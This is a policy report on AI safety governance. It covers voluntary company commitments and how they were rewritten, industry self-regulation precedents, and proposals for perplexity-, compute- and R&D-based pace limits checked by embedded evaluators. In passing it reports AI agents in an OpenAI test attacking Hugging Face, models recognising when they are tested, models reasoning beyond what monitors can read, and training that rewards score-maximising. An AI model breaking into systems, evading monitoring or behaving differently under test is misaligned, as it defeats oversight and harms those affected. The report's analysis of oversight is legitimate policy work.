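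Kapoor and colleagues think many AI executives and some of their fiercest critics wrongly assume that a capable enough model will overcome every obstacle, so the critics concentrate on slowing the models down. They also disagree with people who want to protect existing institutions from any change. With drugs, for example, Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether regulators could make testing faster while keeping it reliable.

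On safety, they want resilience to become central, and call it the most neglected defense. RAND (2026) also argues that resilience should be the main goal of AI policy, and defines it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. The One Percent Rule's *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the examples of engineers preparing to restart a power grid after a cyberattack shuts it down completely, and a country being ready to rerun an election corrupted by a deepfake.

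Resilience is attractive because it works no matter who built the dangerous model. Suppose criminals use AI in 100 serious cyberattacks a year, 60 of them with models from regulated developers. Guardrails that stop half of those 60 prevent 30 attacks. If criminals later switch to open or foreign models and use regulated ones in only 20 of the 100 attacks, the same guardrails prevent 10. Better security that stops 30 percent of all attacks would prevent 30 in either case. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they have good reason to value defenses that work against any model.

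The argument is weaker as a case against guardrails. Hospitals and banks may take years to adopt a new model, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any institution deciding to use them. If organizations change slowly, they will probably also be slow to build defenses, so they need more time. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, as long as preserving the status quo doesn't become the goal.

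Resilience also can't help after a disaster that leaves nobody able to recover. How much this matters depends partly on whether AI will soon automate its own development. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. This fits with what Anthropic's staff told METR about AI's limited role in research. If the gap lasts, society will have longer to prepare. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, which should give some warning if the gap starts to close.

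## Have voluntary commitments been kept?

Better defenses will take years to build. Until then, the public depends largely on precautions that AI companies have promised to take, and people disagree about how far to trust those promises. The White House Accord of September 2026 is too recent to judge, but companies made similar promises in 2023 and 2024. They have mostly kept the ones that took little effort and were easy for outsiders to see. Several companies have since weakened or dropped the most demanding promise, which was to stop if they could not make a model safe.

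### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

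The first version of the White House voluntary commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, so it did not apply to the products the companies were already selling. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies complied.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, based on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

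The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple did worst with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other companies averaged 41. The first seven signers also did better than the next eight. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signers' business practices fit the commitments better. If so, their high scores are weak evidence that the commitments changed what they did.

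Protecting model weights was the weakest area, with an average score of 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and only Anthropic disclosed a program to catch insider threats. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws was the second weakest, at 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps market them.

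These scores can be too low, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it. The scores can also be too high. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. So the 53 percent average shows roughly how many promises an outsider could confirm, under a fairly generous interpretation, a year and a half after the first companies signed, rather than how many the companies kept.

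### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, four major developers agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Some delay is understandable because the institute was new, but this was an early sign that developers might not promptly allow the testing they had agreed to.

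At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made more specific promises by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signers named in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from the United States, Mistral from Europe, G42 from the Middle East, and Samsung and Zhipu from Asia. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't mitigate its risks. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies had joined by then.

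METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten are among the original sixteen signers, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined later. All ten had published something by about the time of the Paris summit, several only days before it. xAI published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but missed that deadline and published one in August 2025. The other six original signers (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) are not on METR's list.

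About 60 percent of the signers kept a promise that only required them to produce a document. The companies closest to the frontier, which matter most for safety, did much better. METR's list dates from around the end of 2025. A newer count would be a weaker measure of voluntary compliance because California and the European Union now require frameworks from the largest developers.

The promise to stop is harder to assess because it takes effect only when a company concludes that it can't control a risk, and each company decides for itself how much risk is too much.

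### How companies rewrote their safety frameworks

Anthropic made the clearest promise to pause. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the promise as covering deployment too.

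Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by July 2026. Some changes were small but came at convenient times for the company. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define tests for the next level of danger before building models at the current one. On May 14, 2025, it stopped requiring its security standard to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued that the main dangers at that level didn't depend on a few employees stealing the model. That argument is reasonable, but it would have been more reassuring if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

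The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic removed the promise to pause. The company's stated reasons describe the prisoner's dilemma. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if careful developers stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

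The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally." It still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."
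- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it does.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change. In April the company added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it did not commit to doing so.

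OpenAI added its own clause about rivals in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, which often paid little attention to these conditions. The conditions are real limits, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them, except for the public announcement, which outsiders can see.

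If a company has five rivals, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of adopting strong safeguards, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Anthropic's second promise would apply only in that third of cases. In the other two-thirds, at least one rival would lack strong safeguards, which could give OpenAI a reason to consider relaxing its requirements. With more rivals, both clauses provide less protection.

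Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. It reasoned that a safeguard does society little good if only one developer uses it.

Google DeepMind has also made its framework stricter in places. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in September that it applies safeguards "before specific CCL thresholds are reached." CCLs are capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, adds earlier warning levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, calls the new version an improvement overall, with better security against insiders and well-funded criminals. But it calls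 the new governance section thin and argues that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some conclude no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. The charge of deceit is fairly weak, because Anthropic had always described the policy as a living document, and it announced the change and recorded it in a public changelog. But a promise to stop is useful mainly because it holds when stopping would hurt the company. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred the new flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast," which Ulysses had his sailors do to him because he knew he would later want to get loose.

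Since then, Anthropic has behaved better than its policy requires. Amodei wrote in October that the company held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. The six-week delay to its next training run was also voluntary. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes a dispute between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI. Amodei lists such sacrifices, while Calvin lists retreats and objects to the large sums Anthropic spends on speeding up its own research. Both lists seem largely accurate. Anthropic has been careful despite its weaker promise, but nobody can now hold it to being careful next time.

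Companies have also begun to separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic did this for California's SB 53, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets California's and Europe's requirements. OpenAI's older framework still covers practices that go beyond the law. Separating the two is sensible drafting, but it may weaken SB 53, because a company has little reason to put an ambitious promise in the document a court can enforce if it can put it in the voluntary one.

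### The latest comparison of companies

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that in 2023 called for a six-month pause, regularly asks a panel of independent experts to grade AI companies. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. The experts grade each company in six areas, using public evidence and the company's survey answers, and the institute converts the grades to the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

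Anthropic ranked first in the index with a C+ and 2.66 points, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. Mistral came last, although it is based in Europe, which has the strictest AI law. The table gives results for four of the six areas.

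| Area | Best grade | Companies that failed, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 4 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | 2 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 6 |

Companies do worst on "existential safety", which covers how well they are preparing to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. This is also the area where a failure would be most serious. They do best in the area that mainly requires them to publish information.

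Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that a panel of reviewers judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The panel called this "moving the goalposts."

The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so its choice of questions may favor harsh grades. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades themselves, because every company answers the same questions. But the ranking also has limits. OpenAI came first for risk assessment, partly because it ran the broadest set of tests. Two weeks after the index appeared, OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had attacked Hugging Face. The graders could see which tests OpenAI ran, but not that it had missed warnings in those tests.

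### What chemical and nuclear companies did

Older industries have tried self-policing for long enough to show results. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical manufacturers feared losing public trust and facing tougher laws, and in 1989 their trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care. Every member had to accept principles and codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. In the program's early years, members assessed their own progress, no outsider verified it, and the association did not expel companies that fell behind.

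Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal data on toxic emissions from chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted by how harmful each substance was. They compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business, so that a company didn't look dirty merely because it was large. Companies with worse records were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested they improved more slowly.

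King and Lenox's explanation is that member companies shared in the program's good reputation whether or not they did the work. The study measured only emissions, so Responsible Care may have helped with other things, such as emergency planning. The study's findings are still a strong reason to be wary of programs that any company can join and that have no enforcement.

The American nuclear industry did better. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them belong to it. Teams that include experienced staff from other companies' plants inspect and rate each plant about every two years. INPO doesn't publish the ratings but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it.

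Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO repeatedly criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in the 1980s, but the plant's owner did not fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board so hard that the company's top executives left. The industry's insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs money even if the regulator does nothing.

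Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after INPO began, but the regulator also tightened its rules in that period, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Both also failed for years to catch corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House Accord |
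|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The member itself | INPO staff and experts from other plants | The company's own team and an auditor it chooses |
| Who has to see the results | The trade association | The industry's chief executives; the regulator has access | The company's board |
| What a bad result can lead to | Nothing, in practice | Peer pressure, higher premiums, a shutdown by the regulator | Nothing specified |

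The Accord has stronger checks than Responsible Care because it requires an outside auditor, but its consequences are much closer to Responsible Care's than to INPO's. Adding consequences like INPO's would require a regulator that can stop a company and insurers that charge careless companies more.

Even that might not be enough, because nuclear operators had an advantage that AI developers lack. In the 1980s most of them were local monopolies with regulated prices, so they lost few customers by teaching each other to run plants safely. They also knew that another meltdown anywhere could shut them all down. AI developers share some of that fear, but they compete for the same customers, and an engineer who inspected a rival's training methods would learn valuable secrets. Independent evaluators therefore suit AI better than inspectors from competing companies. They lack the standing that peers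 have with chief executives, which is another reason they would need a regulator's backing.

### What would settle the question for the 2026 promises

Several of this year's promises have deadlines. The Accord's signers are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In a November 5 post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised to report "in the coming weeks" on how well the company is following its own safety policy.

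Meeting a deadline reveals less about a company than missing one would, because these promises are easy to keep. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months early, the company finished a project to match its paid outside testers at finding jailbreaks. That is a good sign, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a harder test. The company considers it crossed if AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress, and in August it estimated that the speedup was smaller. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private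 figures, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement on the company's website two days later. Anthropic deserves some credit for making this judgment against its commercial interest when it could have waited for clearer evidence. But its policy requires it to slow down at this point only if one of the two conditions about rivals holds. It does have to keep and analyze records of all critical AI development, strengthen security, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. Whether it does these things in 2027 will be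 better evidence than any index, provided the reviewers can report what they find.

Some promises are nearly impossible to check from outside. Anthropic promised to delay its next training run, originally set for November, and to wait 14 days before using a new model in research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day the run starts. Outsiders can't observe the 14-day wait either. The post still treats the delay as real, mainly because Anthropic had already mentioned one in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's computing records could check directly whether it kept both promises.

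A study like King and Lenox's would be the most rigorous way to judge the Accord, but it isn't possible yet. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because federal law required both to report their emissions. AI companies have no equivalent duty, such as having to report every time a model leaves its test environment. The Accord also has only six signers, too few for averages to prove much, so the evidence will have to come from individual cases.

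The most useful test of a voluntary commitment would be a case where keeping it would hurt the company's business. Suppose an auditor concludes a week before a launch that a company's monitoring doesn't work, and a rival has just released a better model. If the company publishes the finding and delays the launch until the auditor is satisfied, that is strong evidence that self-policing works, particularly if it happens at more than one company. If the company launches anyway or replaces the auditor, that is the failure supporters of legislation expect. If the company had rewritten the commitment a month earlier so that the finding no longer mattered, that should also count as a failure, even if it follows the new version perfectly.

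## Can a shared limit be measured and compliance checked?

A company can easily rewrite a promise that it alone defines and checks. A joint limit would be harder to weaken, but it needs a measure that works the same way at every company and an outsider who can check the results. OpenAI proposed a measure in November 2026. Anthropic published its objections on December 4, along with the same kind of data about its own models.

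### What perplexity measures

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. To measure how well it has learned, developers give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability, *p*, that it gave to each actual next token. They average −ln *p* over all the tokens to get the cross-entropy loss, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

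Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The values of −ln *p* are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, the loss, is about 0.77, which gives a perplexity of about 2.15. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI publishes losses, which it calls log-perplexities. Raschka reads them as natural logarithms, the usual convention, and the table converts them to perplexities on that basis. In base 2, GPT-3.5's perplexity would be 1.99 instead of 2.69. The fourth column shows the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

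| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What the model could newly do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Reason usefully step by step |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| Next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% | Unknown |

The perplexities are low partly because the test text is code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training.

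### Why Pachocki wants a limit based on it

In the essay that OpenAI published with these figures, Jakub Pachocki argues that loss has stayed informative while other tests have become less useful. By the time of GPT-4, the benchmarks that researchers had used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 could measure little further progress. Loss kept falling, and new abilities appeared as it did. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76 and suddenly began getting groundbreaking results.

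Pachocki thinks the same could happen in research on pretraining as soon as 2027. Better models would find better ways to pretrain models, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on a concrete milestone they must reach before crossing it. The milestone could be a replacement for today's monitoring of written reasoning. However, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set neither the limit nor a date for it.

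Developers can anticipate when a model will reach a limit on loss, because loss improves fairly predictably with the size of a training run, whereas they often learn what a model can do only after building it. Even Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

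But nobody knows which loss is dangerous. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 and admits he doesn't know what they will be. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Eliezer Yudkowsky says no one predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. This uncertainty is a reason to set the first limit cautiously, but it also makes the limit harder to defend to a company that has to give up money for it.

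Equal reductions in loss may not bring equal gains in ability, either. No text is fully predictable, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor is 0.50, cutting loss from 0.76 to 0.68 removes 31 percent of the removable error. If the floor is 0.65, the same cut removes 73 percent. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so later limits would need to be closer together.

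### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan shares Pachocki's aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he doesn't think loss is good enough as the basis for a limit. His clearest evidence combines OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarizes results on many benchmarks. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

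| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Most of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which loss doesn't measure. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

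The problem seems to extend beyond one odd pair of models. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, including reasoning models.

This is a strong objection to a limit that uses loss alone, but Pachocki had already named the problem and asked for other measurements. A limit could have two parts, for example a loss of 0.89 and a capability score of 145, and stop a model that crossed either threshold. It would stop GPT-4.5 and o3 but still allow o1. The capability score would have its own weaknesses, because developers know it only after they have trained the model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that the abilities most useful for AI research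 are getting harder to measure.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward a model for succeeding. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic's larger pretrained models have also done better on its automated tests of misalignment. IT之家 lists scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Kaplan warns, however, that models have become better at recognizing tests, which weakens this evidence.

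Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which is one of Pachocki's reasons for limiting them. Limiting pretraining might keep models easier to monitor, but it might also encourage the kind of training that more often teaches them to maximize a score. Neither company has published evidence that settles which effect is larger.

### Gaming and comparison

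A company could also make its loss look worse without making its model weaker, and Kaplan thinks this would take almost no resources. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a deliberately silly example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to some tokens that appear in real text. Minus the logarithm of zero is infinite, so the model's loss and perplexity would be infinite.

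An auditor would notice that trick immediately. Subtler cases are harder to judge, because a company may have honest reasons to change its training data or how it splits text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training code and data and try to bring out any abilities the company has hidden. So although a loss limit is a single number, checking compliance depends heavily on access to the company's code, data and models.

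Honest companies can also get different numbers for equally good models. Suppose a text is 1,000 bytes long, and two models give it the same probability, for a total loss of 240. One company's system splits the text into 250 tokens and the other's into 300, so the first company reports a loss of 0.96 per token and the second reports 0.80. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes and converting to base 2 gives 0.346 bits per byte for both. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested using bits per byte for comparisons between companies.

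Microsoft has already shown that two companies' models can be compared directly. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's private test set and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison works because both companies split text into tokens the same way. Faisal reports that Anthropic measures loss on different data, so only the shape of its curve can be compared with OpenAI's. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set. That body would have to keep the text secret, because a model trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss.

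They raise a different problem that a better test wouldn't fix. If companies stop training stronger base models but keep looking for better methods, they build up a stock of unused discoveries. Someone could steal these, or a company that left the agreement could use them to catch up very quickly. They therefore propose limiting research on pretraining methods too, though such research is much harder to check than a training run. They also think further training may already be enough to turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher.

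They would still adopt the limit, because it would slow some progress now and create a standard that companies could improve later. Adopting it seems reasonable if developers treat it as a first draft. The limit would be worse than having none if governments took it as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

### Computing power as a yardstick

Most existing rules base their thresholds on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the European Union's is 10²⁵, and the draft treaty to prohibit superintelligence would set thresholds at 10²⁴ and lower.

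Compute is a popular measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the values a model learns) by the number of tokens of training text, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. This model would be presumed to pose systemic risk under the European rules, but it would be far below California's threshold.

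Until recently, outsiders tended to assume that frontier models were trained with well over 10²⁶ operations. On December 4, Kaplan and his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and a number used far fewer operations. A threshold that legislators chose to catch the most capable models can therefore miss several of them.

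This is because developers have found more efficient ways to train. The research group Epoch AI uses its capabilities index to estimate how much progress comes from better software that reaches the same ability with less compute. A METR employee known as Tenobrus, speaking personally in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, prefers perplexity to compute because a better training method improves a model's loss but may not change how much compute the company uses.

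McCandlish wants to lower the American threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs, as Anthropic has proposed since June, and to add measures of what models can do and how much they speed up research. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. If he is right, the proposal is modest evidence against the view that Anthropic only supports rules that burden its competitors.

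A low compute threshold would cover more harmless models, and efficiency gains would eventually make it too high. Compute is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is, and is probably most useful for deciding which developers need a closer look.

### Three measures from inside Anthropic

A limit on loss or compute applies to a model. In September 2026, Anthropic suggested watching the development process as well. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things to track, with a snapshot of the company's own figures:

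- how much AI research and development AI itself performs
- how well people can oversee, and intervene in, what AI agents do on the company's systems
- how the company divides its computing power

The share of research that AI performs is the measure closest to the danger that worries both companies, but it is easy to misread. Mowshowitz repeats a figure from Nathan Calvin of Encode AI that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI development tasks. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the company would move 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the speed that way would require AI to do half the work. METR's central estimate of Anthropic's speedup was already about double, so either AI also helps a lot with tasks that people lead, or other things contributed. The 26 percent figure also depends on what counts as a task and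 what counts as leading it.

A regular count of how much agent activity OpenAI monitored could have revealed the gap in its monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, and might have prevented some harm. The count wouldn't have shown whether the monitoring software worked.

The figures on computing power would help address the suspicion that companies would use a joint slowdown to save money. If a developer moved chips from building stronger models to safety research, the change should be visible in its figures. Companies would have to agree on what counts as safety research, which each company currently decides for itself.

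| Yardstick | When the developer knows the figure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining, with a forecast beforehand | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Training compute | Before training | Gains from more efficient methods |
| Capability score | After training | Abilities that the tests don't cover |
| Share of research done by AI | Continuously | How much that work really speeds up progress |

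Since each measure misses something different, a limit that combined several would be safer than one based on any single measure. Kaplan proposes roughly this kind of limit, tracking capability after training, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also thinks AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance. But a combined limit would lead to more disputes about whether a company has crossed it, and someone has to settle them.

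### What embedded evaluators can see

Nearly all of these figures come from developers' private records. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company, with access to processes, systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. These evaluators are supposed to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures like the three above. Amodei wrote that by late November Anthropic had begun working with some. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluator.

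From August 12 to October 29, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This is the best example so far of outside access to an AI developer's internal information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, and benchmark results for unreleased models. METR also saw the company's forecasts for future models and interviewed its staff. An outside inspector with that material could check whether a developer had kept to a limit on loss or compute.

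Continuing access matters because a brief visit can miss a breach. Suppose a company runs 1,000 training jobs in a quarter and 5 of them break the agreement. An inspector who examines 50 at random has about a 23 percent chance of picking at least one of the 5. Examining 500 raises the chance to about 97 percent. In the game between two companies, a fine of 5 deters racing only if the chance of incurring it is above 20 percent, so inspecting 50 jobs would barely be enough. An embedded evaluator can do better than either random inspection by examining the largest jobs first.

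Some promises would remain hard to check even then. An evaluator could tell from computing logs that Anthropic had used a new model during its 14-day waiting period, but would have to understand the research well enough to judge whether it was exempt as safety work.

Each developer currently chooses its own evaluators and can decide how long to keep them, and there is no common rule on who should pay. A public body could make evaluators less dependent on the companies they inspect by collecting a levy from all frontier developers and assigning evaluators to each one. Part of that arrangement already exists in New York, where large developers will fund the new AI office.

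### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic said the information it removed from METR's public report was confidential and could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate reason, since publishing a better training method would work against the purpose of pacing. It would also suit a company that wants to keep its methods from competitors, and readers can't tell how much each motive influenced the removals.

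Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. A law could improve on this without exposing trade secrets by requiring that the full findings go to a regulator, as the FRONTIER Act would.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An earlier review shows how much less an evaluator can conclude without that access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. It based this on eight claims, including that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely. One limitation it listed was that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

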